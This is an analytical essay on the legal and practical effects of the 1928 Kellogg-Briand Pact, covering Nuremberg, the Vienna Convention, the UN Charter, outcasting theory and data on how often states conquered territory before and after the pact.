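Governments were free to ignore the views of a private society, and Congress took the opposite approach in the Neutrality Act of 1935, which provided for an embargo on arms to both sides in a foreign war. Whether a neutral country could help one side became an urgent question in September 1940, when the United States gave Britain fifty old destroyers in return for leases on naval bases. Robert Jackson, the Attorney General, had approved the exchange in an opinion that dealt mainly with American statutes. Edwin Borchard, who had criticised the pact in 1929, replied that no one could reconcile the exchange with neutrality.

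Hersch Lauterpacht, who was in the United States at the time, argued that the pact had changed the law in a memorandum for Jackson, which Hathaway and Shapiro quote. He wrote that the pact, by making wars in breach of it unlawful, had "destroyed the historical and juridical foundations" of neutrality in the sense of absolute impartiality. He concluded that neutral states were allowed, but not obliged, to help a victim.

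In March 1941 Congress passed the Lend-Lease Act, which let the President supply war material to any country whose defence he considered vital to that of the United States. Later that month Jackson defended the policy in a speech for the Inter-American Bar Association in Havana that drew on Lauterpacht's argument. He said any plan of international reconstruction had to start from the outlawry of war, and that lawyers should supply what sanctions they could to "make renunciation of war a living principle".

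The historian Daniel Gorman, reviewing *The Internationalists* for the roundtable, wrote that nobody in 1940 spoke of the pact's promise while the Axis armies advanced. Lauterpacht's campaign shows that this is too strong. But Hathaway and Shapiro go too far in the other direction when they say that the pact permitted the United States to help the Allies. Washington had already handed over the destroyers on other grounds, and Jackson gave his speech about two weeks after Lend-Lease became law. President Roosevelt wanted to keep Britain in the war for strategic reasons. The pact gave his officials a useful legal justification for taking sides openly while the country was still at peace.

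No later treaty explicitly states Lauterpacht's rule. The Charter forbids UN members to assist a state against which the UN is taking enforcement action, but it does not specify what a neutral may do when the Security Council is deadlocked. Lawyers debated this question again after 2022, when Western governments armed Ukraine. Most states now impose sanctions on an aggressor without worrying that they are breaching neutrality, which is a large change from 1914. The documents that began this change cite the pact, but its place in the law today depends on practice and interpretation.

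### Treaties signed under threat

Under the older law, a treaty was void if the victor had coerced the envoy personally, such as by holding a pistol to his head. Threats against his country, such as to burn its capital, did not invalidate a treaty, because otherwise hardly any peace treaty would have bound the loser.

In 1932, Stimson and the League Assembly both refused to recognize any "treaty or agreement" obtained in violation of the pact. These refusals guided other governments in dealing with a forced treaty but did not settle whether it still bound the state that had signed it. In March 1939, Hitler and Göring threatened to bomb Prague until the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, signed a document placing his people under German protection. Germany and Czechoslovakia were both parties to the pact, but no treaty in force contained a general rule that made such a signature invalid.

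Lauterpacht was again important in changing this. In 1953, as the International Law Commission's rapporteur on treaties, he proposed that a treaty imposed by unlawful force should be invalid. He reasoned that once the law forbids force, it can no longer uphold the treaties that force produces. In its 1966 commentary on the final draft, the Commission wrote that with the Covenant and the pact, opinion had begun to turn against such treaties, and that the war crimes trials and the Charter had consolidated the change.

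The result was Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by the threat or use of force in violation of the principles of international law in the UN Charter. The drafters mentioned the pact in their explanation of the rule but not in the rule itself. In 1973 the International Court of Justice said there could be little doubt that the rule was part of contemporary law.

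The rule is narrower than it looks. At the Vienna conference, nineteen states, mostly from the developing world, wanted "force" to include economic and political pressure. Western governments resisted, and the conference instead condemned such pressure in a separate declaration that is not part of the convention. The rule also applies only to unlawful force, so it does not release a defeated aggressor from the peace terms its opponents impose.

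### Nuremberg

In August 1945 the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union agreed in London on a charter for the trial of the main German leaders. One of its charges was the crime against peace, which covered planning or waging "a war of aggression, or a war in violation of international treaties". Clark compares the London talks with later negotiations on the crime of aggression and finds that drafters in both had to decide whether to define the elements of the offence in detail or leave them to the judges. The French delegate, André Gros, doubted that international law yet made individuals criminally liable for starting a war.

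The defence made the same point at the trial, arguing that no one may be punished under a law that did not exist at the time of the act, and that in 1939 no treaty had made aggressive war a crime, fixed a penalty for it or created a court to try it. Hermann Jahrreiss, who presented this argument in July 1946, quoted Briand's claim that the pact had stripped war of its legality. He answered that the system had collapsed before 1939 and that punishing statesmen for their state's breach would be new law.

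In their 1946 judgment, the Nuremberg judges first relied on the London charter, which made aggressive war a crime. Because the charter bound them, they said, it was "not strictly necessary" to decide what the law had been before it.

They also argued that the ban on retroactive punishment was a principle of justice, not a limit on sovereignty. It was meant to protect people who could not have known they were doing wrong. The defendants, or at least some of them, must have known that Germany had signed treaties outlawing recourse to war, so, they reasoned, letting them go unpunished would have been unjust.

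The judges then relied mainly on the pact to establish the law as it stood in 1939. It bound 63 nations when war broke out, including Germany, Italy and Japan. In their view, renouncing war as an instrument of national policy necessarily meant that such a war was illegal, and that those who planned and waged it were committing a crime. To answer the objection that the pact set no penalties, they compared it to the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, which does not describe violations as crimes, set any sentence or mention a court. Military tribunals had nevertheless punished soldiers for such violations for many years. The judges considered aggressive war equally illegal and far more serious.

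The third argument is hard to fault in claiming that the pact made aggressive war illegal, but much weaker in claiming that this made it a crime for individuals. Armies had long tried enemy soldiers for war crimes, and the Hague rules developed alongside that practice, but no court had ever convicted anyone of starting a war. The Allies had planned to try the German Kaiser after the First World War, but the charge was an offence against "international morality and the sanctity of treaties", and the Netherlands refused to hand him over.

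The judges also cited earlier texts that called aggressive war an international crime, including a draft treaty of 1923, the Geneva Protocol of 1924 and the League's declaration of 1927. None was a binding treaty. Diplomats in the 1920s had used the word "crime" in these texts but left it out of the pact.

Scholars interpret the judgment differently. Gorman holds that the judges based their decision on the evil of the acts, which they believed deserved retroactive punishment. Hathaway and Shapiro hold that the pact made the crime of aggression legally possible. John Mueller, a political scientist and another reviewer in the roundtable, accepts that the pact supplied a convenient rationale but thinks the victors would have held a trial without it.

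The text gives Gorman some support, since the judges said their argument from fairness was enough to reject the objection. But that argument also depends on the pact. The defendants could know they were doing wrong because Germany had signed treaties outlawing war, and the pact was the most general of these. Only the appeal to the London charter does not depend on the pact. Mueller's point is compatible with this, because the victors could have wanted a trial for political reasons and still needed the pact to justify one of the charges.

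The judges also closed a gap that Kellogg had left. The defence argued that only Germany could decide whether it had needed to invade Norway in self-defence. The judges replied that a claim of self-defence must ultimately be open to investigation and adjudication "if international law is ever to be enforced". They then examined the claim and rejected it.

The Nuremberg judges convicted twelve defendants of crimes against peace. The charge mattered most for Rudolf Hess, Hitler's former deputy, because the judges acquitted him of war crimes and crimes against humanity but still sentenced him to life imprisonment. Everyone they sentenced to death was also convicted of atrocities. In a later Nuremberg case, against members of the SS killing squads in eastern Europe, an American court again quoted both the pact's substantive articles in full (Nuernberg Military Tribunal).

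### Pal's dissent at Tokyo

The majority of the judges at the Tokyo trial adopted the Nuremberg reasoning in 1948 and found nearly all the defendants guilty of crimes against peace. Radhabinod Pal, the Indian judge, would have acquitted every defendant on every charge. He argued that the pact had not made any kind of war illegal, let alone criminal. He relied on Kellogg's assurances about self-defence and reasoned that a state has no legal obligation if it can always excuse itself, so war remained outside the law.

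He also objected that such a law would have made European rule in Asia permanent unless the colonial powers chose to leave. He thought states were not ready to treat war as a crime while they had no lawful way to correct such injustices.

Pal was right about what Kellogg had said. The majority answered that a state may decide in the first instance whether to defend itself but cannot make the final judgment on whether it was justified. The majority's reading is more workable, since under Pal's the parties would have promised nothing. Pal's objection to treating an illegal war as a crime is harder to answer. The Dutch judge, Bert Röling, who also dissented, admitted that the charge was retroactive. He thought it acceptable to punish men who had known what they were doing, but he would not have imposed a death sentence for aggression alone.

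The Nuremberg judges included one from the Soviet Union, which had itself invaded Poland and Finland in 1939, and Mueller notes that Stalin was not on trial. This selectiveness made the trials less just, but it does not settle what the law was. In December 1946 the UN General Assembly unanimously affirmed the legal principles of the Nuremberg charter and judgment. That vote did more than anything in the pact to establish aggressive war as a crime for the future. States did not agree on a definition of the crime for the International Criminal Court until 2010, and that definition refers to violations of the UN Charter without mentioning the pact.

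### Where did Article 2(4) come from?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids members to use force, or threaten to use it, against any state's territory or independence, or in any way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. It covers "force" and not just "war", which removes the excuse Japan had used in Manchuria, and it also extends to threats.

Hathaway and Shapiro see the article as the pact's direct successor. They begin with the Atlantic Charter of August 1941, in which Roosevelt and Churchill renounced territorial gains and said that all nations must come to abandon the use of force. The Allied governments endorsed this programme in January 1942. James Shotwell, who had helped Briand start the negotiations in 1927, then wrote an early draft for the new organisation at the State Department, dated 31 July 1942. Hathaway and Shapiro believe they were the first to connect him with that draft.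 On their account, the Americans took the 1928 ban and added a means of enforcement.

Stephen Wertheim disputes that the discovery was new and that it shows the pact's influence. The historians Andrew Johnstone and Christopher O'Sullivan had already noted that Shotwell wrote the draft, and neither drew that conclusion from it. The draft provided for a directorate of great powers and no general assembly. Shotwell had always wanted a ban that states would enforce, so his role in the planning does not show that the planners were following the pact. Wertheim argues that they drew mainly on the League, the British Empire and the Allied councils of the First World War, all of which they associated with armed force. He quotes Isaiah Bowman, a geographer among the planners, who wrote in 1940 that "only force will make and keep a good peace". In their reply, Hathaway and Shapiro repeat that the State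 Department drafted the Charter but do not address what Shotwell's draft contained.

Wertheim is more convincing about the UN's institutions. The Security Council has no counterpart in the pact, and its obvious model is the League Council. Even some of the wording of Article 2(4) comes from the League. The great powers' proposals of 1944 banned the threat or use of force in general terms. At San Francisco in 1945, Australia had the words "territorial integrity or political independence" added, which echo Article 10 of the League Covenant.

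The 1928 pact banned war completely, whereas the League Covenant had allowed members to go to war once they had exhausted its procedures. From 1929 the League's Assembly tried to amend the Covenant to include the complete ban, and governments such as those of Bulgaria and China wrote in support in 1931. The effort failed, partly because the amendment would have required members to impose sanctions in more wars. States had accepted the ban when the pact attached no penalties to it, but several did not want this extra duty.

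The UN Charter combined the two in 1945. Neither Article 2(4) nor the Atlantic Charter names the pact, so its influence there is an inference from the similarity of the rules and from the people involved. The inference is reasonable because the pact was the only worldwide treaty before 1945 that renounced war without the Covenant's procedural exceptions, and the men who wrote the UN Charter knew it well. But this does not show that they would have left out such a ban without the pact.

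The UN Charter's enforcement is also incomplete. It allows self-defence only until the Security Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain international peace and security, and a state that defends itself must report to the Council at once. But the Charter sets no automatic penalty for breaching Article 2(4), its ban on the use of force. The Council decides case by case whether to act, and each of its five permanent members can veto action against itself.

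## How could a ban without penalties change what states do?

### The sceptic's model

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker faces no penalty for making or breaking it. A treaty without penalties looks like a good example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three states in ten would attack a weaker neighbour if they expected to profit. If signing carries no penalty and refusing looks bad, all ten sign. A neighbour who reads the list of signatories still faces a three-in-ten chance that any one of them is a potential attacker, so the signatures give it no information. Signing doesn't change the decision to attack either, because a government that expects gains of 100 and losses of 80 from a war comes out 20 ahead whether or not it has signed.

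A decade before the pact, French planners wanted a league of nations that could enforce its rules. The French commission that designed one in 1917 and 1918 wanted legal, economic and military sanctions, and French proposals even included an international armed force, according to Peter Jackson's introduction to Jackson and colleagues.

*Outcasting* (Hathaway and Shapiro, 2011) sets out the lawyers' version of this scepticism, which holds that real law must be able to change behaviour through the threat of physical force. On this view, international law has no police, so it cannot be real law or matter in the way that law does. The paper describes enforcement as a chain of rules. One rule forbids parking in front of a fire hydrant, the next imposes a fine, and another lets officials impound the car of anyone who does not pay. The pact had the first rule, the ban on war, but no later rule that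 required anyone to act.

The sceptic's conclusion assumes that breaking the promise has no consequences, which is true only if nobody treats the promise-breaker differently afterwards. Political scientists who study non-aggression pacts have proposed two reasons this assumption might be wrong. A leader who breaks a public promise may lose support at home, and a public pact may persuade outsiders that a rivalry is over, which gives its parties something to lose.

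Statements that are easy to make can still be informative when the people exchanging them want the same thing. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road both gain from agreeing to keep left, and neither gains by lying. An invader and its victim don't share an interest like this, but the governments watching them may.

### Agreeing on what counts as a breach

A ban without penalties could make it easier for governments to act together against conquest. If a dozen governments opposed a conquest, each might be willing to stop trading with the conqueror if most of the others did, but one that acted alone would lose the trade and achieve nothing. Before 1928, governments also lacked a common test for judging a conquest. The invader usually had a grievance, and each government could weigh it differently. Under a general ban, they only have to decide whether a state took territory by force, which is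 simpler than deciding whose claim was better. Each government can then predict more easily how the others will judge an invasion, and therefore what they will do.

A vague rule makes it hard for states to agree that a breach has occurred. Because Kellogg had left self-defence undefined, a government that wanted to go on trading with an accused state could always say it was unclear whether that state had broken the pact. Even a clear verdict is not enough. The League quickly and clearly ruled against Italy in 1935, yet its members exempted oil from their sanctions. Agreement on the breach removes an excuse for inaction, but each government still has to accept the losses that come with acting.

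### Outcasting

Hathaway and Shapiro's main reply to the sceptic is that law can be enforced without police or armies. One way is outcasting, which they define as "denying the disobedient the benefits of social cooperation and membership" and trace back to medieval Iceland and the law of the Catholic Church. Other states can carry it out, so an international body needs no force of its own. In *Outcasting* (2011), a summary for the law blog Opinio Juris, they stress that the term means much more than shaming.

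Their most developed example is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Nobody can punish a country by denying it the ozone layer's protection, so the drafters created a separate benefit that could be withdrawn. Parties may trade certain substances only with other parties, and a party that exceeds its production limits can lose that right. If the treaty organisation suspends the right, every other party must stop trading those substances with the violator, including parties the violation did not specially harm.

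Under the pact's preamble, a state that violated the pact lost only the other parties' promise not to make war on it, which was a very weak form of outcasting. Hathaway and Shapiro argued in 2011 that enforced law needs some party "tasked with using coercion", even if that party is outside the organisation that made the rule. The pact gave nobody this task, so by their test it was barely enforced. Stimson's refusal to recognise Japanese gains, and later the general rule of non-recognition, supplied more of the missing enforcement.

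Hathaway and Shapiro acknowledge that outcasting has limits. It requires existing cooperation to withdraw, and Burma in 2011 was already so isolated that other states had little left to take away. It also requires enough participants to make exclusion hurt, and they must be able to detect violations. Outcasting also favours strong states. When Antigua won a World Trade Organization case against the United States over internet gambling, the arbitrator allowed it to suspend obligations worth $21 million a year, but it had not done so by the time of the article. Antigua bought 58.2 per cent of its imports from the United States in 2007 and depended on the country for its security.

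Exclusion has another limit that matters even more for conquest. It works without violence when the benefit depends entirely on the states doing the excluding, as when a government refuses a loan. It is weaker when the violator only needs others to leave it alone. A port can order an unsafe tanker to stay, but if the crew ignores the order, someone may have to stop the ship by force. Similarly, foreign governments can deny a conqueror loans, markets and recognition, but they may need force to take back land its army already holds.

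### Changing what governments want

A ban may also change a government's aims, which the sceptic's model treats as fixed. If ministers and voters come to see conquest as a crime, an official who proposes annexing a province has to defend the goal itself before anyone discusses the gains and losses. Eventually nobody proposes it, so nobody weighs them. Such a change would not need a penalty, but it would take time and would have to reach the countries capable of conquest, which British anger over Ethiopia in 1935 did not.

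This mechanism is the hardest to test, because a treaty can just as easily be the result of a change in attitudes as its cause. In Jackson and colleagues, John Mueller argues that the First World War had already made war unacceptable and that the pact "worked to codify a pre-existing norm". A written rule might still help an attitude outlast the generation that formed it, but that would be a smaller effect than creating the attitude.

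### When does conquest stop paying?

An example with invented numbers shows how much outcasting would have to achieve. A state is considering seizing a neighbour's province, which would be worth 100 to a conqueror whose title everyone recognised. Taxes, crops and minerals that the conqueror uses at home account for 40 of this, exports for 30, foreign loans secured on the province for 15, and sales of land and mining rights to foreigners for 15. The attacker has an 80 per cent chance of winning, and the war costs it 50 whether it wins or loses. Its expected gain is 0.8 × 100 − 50 = 30, so it attacks.

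Suppose ten other states of equal size provide all the foreign trade, loans and buyers. If one refuses to recognise the conquest, its banks will not lend against a mine whose former owner might win it back in court, and its investors will not pay full price for land with a doubtful title. Suppose it also closes its market to the province's exports. Each refusal then removes 6, a tenth of the 60 that depends on foreigners. If *n* states refuse, the expected gain is 0.8 × (100 − 6*n*) − 50, or 30 − 4.8*n*.

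| Invented values | No state refuses | Six refuse | Seven refuse | All ten refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used at home | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Exports | 30 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Loans | 15 | 6 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Resale of land and rights | 15 | 6 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Value of the province | 100 | 64 | 58 | 40 |
| Expected gain after the cost of war | +30 | +1.2 | −3.6 | −18 |

Conquest stops being profitable when the seventh state refuses. The first six refusals reduce the profit but would not stop a government that cared only about profit.

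The result depends heavily on what the remaining states do. If they pick up half of the business that the others turn down, the conqueror loses 3 per refusal instead of 6. With nine states refusing and one still trading, the expected gain is 0.8 × 73 − 50 = 8.4, so a single large holdout can make the conquest worthwhile despite the nine refusals. American oil companies threatened to act in roughly this way in 1935.

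Whether outcasting deters an attack also depends on why the attacker wants the land. Suppose the province contains a harbour that the conqueror's navy needs, which raises the province's value at home from 40 to 70. Then even if all ten states refuse, the expected gain is 0.8 × 70 − 50 = 6. Outcasting cannot deter this attack, because the conqueror can get most of what it wants without other states' cooperation.

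Each state that refuses also gives up business, say worth 2. A government that expects no others to refuse would lose 2 without preventing the conquest. If it expects exactly six others to refuse, its own choice decides whether the conquest is profitable, and refusing makes sense as long as preventing conquest is worth more than 2 to it. If it expects seven others to refuse, it would rather keep trading and rely on them. A clear public ban can help governments expect one another to act, but it doesn't remove the temptation to rely on others, which is one reason the Montreal Protocol makes participation compulsory. The refusals also deter an attacker only if it foresees them before it invades, since by the time governments announce them it has already borne the expense of the war.

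### The Baltic states, 1940 to 1991

Soviet troops occupied Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in June 1940, and the Soviet Union annexed all three in August. All four countries were parties to the pact. On 23 July Sumner Welles, the acting US Secretary of State, condemned the takeover, and the United States refused to recognise it until the three countries regained independence, according to the University of Maryland's *United States Non-Recognition Policy*. Few other refusals to recognise a conquest lasted as long, so the case is a good test of what non-recognition can do.

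The United States first withheld Baltic gold. On 13 July the Lithuanian and Latvian central banks, by then under Soviet control, telegraphed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to transfer their gold to the Soviet State Bank. Two days later President Roosevelt froze Baltic property in the United States. The Soviet government protested that it had bought the gold and that the transfer orders were binding. According to the U.S. State Department's *The Acting Secretary of State to the Chargé in the Soviet Union*, the American government replied that ownership could not pass without a Treasury licence, and that it had to protect the rightful owners against instructions given under duress.

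The United States also detained Baltic ships in American ports. Loy Henderson, a State Department official, had warned in 1940 that the Soviets planned to charter such ships, call them into Soviet ports and nationalise them. Principle was not the only consideration, since he left the Maritime Commission to judge whether keeping the ships would benefit the American government.

The three countries kept their diplomatic missions in the United States, and the frozen assets helped to pay for them. The Soviet government objected to this at a high level. Umansky (1941), in *Memorandum of Oral Statement Made by the Ambassador of the Soviet Union*, told Welles that relations could not really improve until the missions closed and the ships and funds went to Moscow. He also argued that the policy did not apply to the Baltic states. When the United States recognised them in 1922, it had restated its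 opposition to breaking up Russian territory, and Umansky described the annexation as a reunion.

The same memorandum shows that the United States withheld little else. Most of it concerns American machine tools ordered by the Soviet Union. Washington had licensed 40.6 per cent of the equipment that Soviet buyers had inspected and accepted, and was holding back or requisitioning the rest. The two governments were also discussing shipping and imports of Soviet gold and silver. Later that month, Washington lifted its "moral embargo", an informal ban on certain exports imposed after Soviet aircraft bombed Finnish civilians. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, the United States sent Moscow some $11 billion in wartime aid. Non-recognition continued throughout, but it did not stop the two countries from cooperating.

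Other governments were less consistent. Britain also blocked Baltic gold, bank balances and securities, as a minister told the House of Lords in August 1940 (Hansard (1940)). Two days later the Evening Post's *THE BALTIC GOLD* (1940) reported that R. A. Butler, a junior foreign minister, saw no reason why Britain and the Soviet Union should not reach a settlement. Britain came to accept the annexation as a fact while denying that it was lawful. In the late 1960s it used the gold to settle British claims against the Soviet Union, and in the 1990s it compensated the restored Baltic states. Most governments neither recognised the annexation nor expressly refused to, and scholars still disagree about how to classify their silence.

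Non-recognition denied Moscow some money and ships and an undisputed legal title, but Moscow still gained the territory, its people, its taxes and its ports, and the mass deportations that followed were not prevented. In the terms of the worked example, most of the value lay in what the Soviet Union could use itself, including a buffer against Germany and naval bases on the Baltic, and foreign governments reduced the rest only slightly. Any leader in Moscow who had foreseen the whole American response would probably have annexed the three states anyway.

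The collapse of Soviet power, together with the Baltic independence movements that helped bring it about, explains the independence of the three Baltic states better than the US policy of non-recognition does. The other twelve Soviet republics also became independent in 1991, although the United States had no comparable policy of refusing to recognise Soviet rule over them. In a joint statement published by the Latvian Foreign Ministry, the US Secretary of State and the three Baltic foreign ministers credited Welles's declaration with establishing a framework for the Baltic states' legal survival and eventual restoration, but they were marking its eightieth anniversary, when generous credit is to be expected.

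The policy had more effect on the form independence took. Mälksoo (2022), in *Illegal Annexation and State Continuity*, calls it unique that other states recognised the Baltic countries as the same states that had disappeared 51 years earlier. One consequence was that Estonia and Latvia restored citizenship automatically to pre-1940 citizens and their descendants but required many people who had settled there under Soviet rule to apply. In a preface to the book, the international lawyer Martti Koskenniemi wonders whether the change could have been so peaceful without legal concepts that all sides could use. It is plausible that these concepts helped, but hard to prove. He also notes that recognition of continuity did not automatically restore the arrangements of 1940, and Baltic borders with Russia remained in dispute.

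This policy is only loosely linked to the pact. Neither Welles's declaration nor the memorandum on the gold mentioned the treaty. The freeze was partly a wartime measure to keep assets away from occupiers. It extended an order that Roosevelt had issued for Norway and Denmark after Germany invaded them in April 1940, and had then applied to the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg and France. Mälksoo nevertheless places the legal developments that mattered for the Baltic case between 1928 and 1945, and he does not apply his argument to earlier annexations such as that of Hawaii in 1898.

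### Do treaties in general work?

One case cannot show how often promises change behaviour. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest attempt to find out. The team searched 11 databases and screened 24,096 records, as Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties between more than two countries, and could statistically combine the results of 82.

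Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect on average. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement mechanisms were associated with better results; procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not. Poirier and Hoffman conclude in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that, without enforcement, future treaties in these other fields are unlikely to be worth the effort and may do harm.

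This finding seems to count against the pact, a security treaty with no enforcement mechanism, but it also supports Hathaway and Shapiro's claim that states can enforce rules without violence. Poirier and Hoffman's examples of enforcement, financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies, are both forms of outcasting. The finding does not support the hope that states will enforce rules reliably when a treaty leaves it to them. The success of trade treaties also fits Hathaway and Shapiro's theory, because membership brings each country private benefits that the others can withdraw. In the Nautilus interview *Do International Treaties Work?*, Mathieu Poirier said that trade treaties worked with or without formal enforcement.

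The team planned the comparison by enforcement mechanism in advance, which makes it less likely that they picked out a chance result. But the published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, used a broader idea of enforcement that included "naming and shaming" as well as fines and legal penalties. Anyone applying the result to another treaty needs to check which kind of enforcement they mean.

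The team also found that studies measuring a treaty's effects from signing reported larger effects than studies measuring from ratification, when a state formally accepts the treaty, and that studies measuring from entry into force found none. Hoffman and his colleagues infer that treaties work mainly because negotiating and signing them changes what governments regard as normal, and less through their later legal force. If so, a treaty without penalties could still have some effect. But governments may also sign when they have already decided to change course, which would produce the same pattern.

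This selection problem runs through all research on treaties. States prefer to make promises they already intend to keep. If peaceful states sign a treaty against war and remain peaceful, their record of compliance will be excellent even if the treaty did nothing. Selection can also make a treaty look worse than it is. Poirier and Hoffman report that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful measured effects of any treaty, including increases in child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them. Enforcement clauses raise the same difficulty, since governments may accept penalties mainly where they expect to comply. Researchers have statistical methods to correct for these choices, but all of them rely on assumptions that are hard to check.

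Some studies of non-aggression pacts, the treaties most similar to the Kellogg-Briand Pact, find that they make conflict less likely, while others find no effect. The results may differ because researchers have counted different kinds of treaty as non-aggression pacts.

This kind of research is even harder for the Kellogg-Briand Pact because nearly every state joined it, including those that went on to attack their neighbours, which leaves no useful group of non-members for comparison. Researchers have to compare the world before the pact with the world after it, and any difference could also be due to the Second World War, nuclear weapons or the end of the European empires.

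## Did conquest decline after the pact, and when?

Hathaway and Shapiro made this before-and-after comparison by counting conquests. As they explain in Jackson and colleagues, their dataset has more than 800 entries covering territorial exchanges between states from 1816 to 2014. They built it on data from the Correlates of War project, in which political scientists compile countable records of wars and related events. The latest edition of the project's list, *Territorial Change (v6)* (2019), gives the date and type of each exchange, the land involved, and the sides that gained and lost it.

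The list includes peaceful territorial changes as well as violent ones. Hathaway and Shapiro treated a change as conquest if it happened during a militarised conflict or through a lesser degree of force. A province that changes hands in a war counts, and so could an island that a navy takes without a fight, but a purchase or an arbitration award does not. Each conquest counts equally in a yearly count, whether the territory is a reef or a country.

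The Correlates of War list covers territorial changes in which at least one party is a state the project recognises, so it can include France's seizure of an African kingdom but not one unrecognised kingdom's conquest of another. Colonial conquest makes up much of the nineteenth-century total. Hathaway and Shapiro attribute a good deal of the land taken late in that century to the European scramble for Africa, in a passage quoted in the American Journal of International Law's review of *The Internationalists*.

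### Fewer conquests and much less land

Between 1816 and 1928, states made an average of 1.21 conquests a year, or about one every ten months, and took 295,486 square kilometres a year, roughly the area of Italy. Both figures fell only slightly from 1929 to 1948. After 1948, the rate dropped to 0.26 conquests a year, or about one every four years, and the area to 14,950 square kilometres a year. The percentages and the last row of this table are calculated from these figures.

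| | 1816–1928 | 1949–2014 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquests a year | 1.21 | 0.26 | 79% |
| Square kilometres a year | 295,486 | 14,950 | 95% |
| Square kilometres per conquest | about 244,000 | about 57,500 | 76% |

The area figures depend heavily on three decades. Nicholas Mulder, a historian of economic sanctions, analyses the same data in *Trade, Statehood, and Conquest* (Humanity). He reports that imperial powers conquered 6 million square kilometres in the 1870s, nearly 9 million in the 1880s and over 7 million in the 1890s. Those decades account for about two-thirds of the pre-1929 total. Without them, the earlier average would be about 137,000 square kilometres a year, and the later fall would be 89 per cent instead of 95.

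The size of the decline also depends on how individual cases are coded. The later average implies a total of just under a million square kilometres for 1949 to 2014, which is less than the area of Tibet. Chinese troops took control of Tibet in 1950 and 1951, so the figures must exclude it, presumably because China already claimed it and almost no government treated it as a separate state. Including Tibet would more than double the later total, though the decline would still be about 89 per cent. There is a case for including it, since the nineteenth-century figures cover many peoples whom the conquering powers did not recognise as states either.

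The fall in the number of conquests is less sensitive to missed cases. A rate of 0.26 a year over 66 years means about 17 conquests, against about 137 in the earlier period. If ten more had been missed, the later rate would be 0.41 a year, still about two-thirds below the earlier rate of 1.21. More than sixty would have to be missing for the two rates to be equal.

### The risk to a single state

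When there are more states, the same number of conquests means a lower risk for each. Hathaway and Shapiro wrote in a New York Times article, discussed in History News Network's *Did Outlawing War Actually Work?*, that the average state's chance of suffering a conquest in any given year fell from 1.33 per cent before the pact to 0.17 per cent later.

The annual risk of conquest is the number of conquests per year divided by the number of states. In the earlier period, 1.21 conquests a year and a risk of 1.33 per cent imply about 91 states. In the later period, 0.26 conquests a year and a risk of 0.17 per cent imply about 153. The risk fell by a factor of 7.8, with fewer conquests accounting for a factor of 4.7 and more states for a factor of 1.7. If the number of states had stayed at 91, the later risk would have been 0.29 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, where the two effects add, the growth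 in the number of states explains about a quarter of the fall.

Other counts of states are much lower for the early period. Mulder finds 23 recognised states in the Correlates of War data for 1816 and 45 for 1914, and Human Progress' *The Long Peace* gives about 50 for 1946 and nearly 200 today. The midpoints of these ranges, 34 and 125, are crude averages for the two periods, but using them changes the result considerably.

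The authors may have used a longer list of states, such as Tanisha Fazal's *State Membership in the International System*, which adds polities that the Correlates of War leaves out and gives many others earlier entry dates. Or they may have calculated the risk only from conquests of recognised states, leaving out most colonial conquests. The table shows how much the choice affects the result.

| Assumption | Yearly risk before | Yearly risk after | Share of the fall due to more states |
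|---|---|---|---|
| All conquests, 91 and 153 states | 1.33% | 0.17% | about 25% |
| All conquests, 34 and 125 states | 3.6% | 0.21% | about 46% |
| Only conquests of recognised states, 34 and 125 states | 1.33% | 0.17% | about 63% |

The second row overstates the early risk to recognised states because it includes conquests of African kingdoms but leaves those kingdoms out of the count of states that could be conquered. In the third row, conquests of recognised states fall only by about half, from 0.45 to 0.21 a year, and most of the drop in risk per state comes from there being more states. Conquest became rarer under all three assumptions, but the 87 per cent fall in risk per state is not a good measure of how much states changed their behaviour.

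Hathaway and Shapiro might object to separating the two factors. They argue that the number of states more than tripled after the Second World War partly because the end of conquest let small states survive. Mulder replies that the number had already nearly doubled between 1816 and 1914, under the old rules.

The new states also lower the average risk without making older ones safer. Adding a remote island state, for example, does nothing for a country with a powerful rival next door. Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist, points out in National Geographic's *Study Challenges Theory Modern Nations Are Less Warlike* that countries have on average become smaller, weaker and further apart. The article gives the example of Uruguay, which could realistically fight only Argentina or Brazil.

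The description of the older risk as once in a human lifetime matches the yearly figure of 1.33 per cent, which means one conquest every 75 years on average. If the risk were the same every year, about 63 per cent of states would lose territory at least once in 75 years, some of them several times. With 34 states and all conquests counted, the average interval would be 28 years. The later figure of 0.17 per cent means one conquest in about 590 years, which fits the description "once or twice in a millennium".

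### When did conquest become rare?

Most of the decline in conquest came after 1948, twenty years after the pact was signed. History News Network places the major shift between 1928 and 1948, but the authors say conquests declined only slightly in those years. Their dates do support a contrast between the period before the pact and the period after the Second World War.

Mulder objects to where they begin the comparison. He argues that by averaging everything from 1816 to 1928, they miss that conquest had nearly stopped before the pact existed. He counts 21 transfers and exchanges of territory between March 1921, when the Polish-Soviet War ended, and April 1928. Most came from border treaties, League decisions or arbitration, and only two involved force. The United States annexed Kingman Reef, a shoal in the Pacific, in 1922. Lithuania occupied the Klaipėda region on the Baltic in January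 1923, during a revolt in which fourteen people died. The two territories covered about 2,850 square kilometres in total.

Two forcible changes in seven years is a rate of about 0.28 a year, almost the same as the 0.26 that Hathaway and Shapiro report for the period after 1948. At the 1816–1928 average, there would have been eight or nine. If the risk had been constant at that average, only about one seven-year period in a hundred would have had two or fewer.

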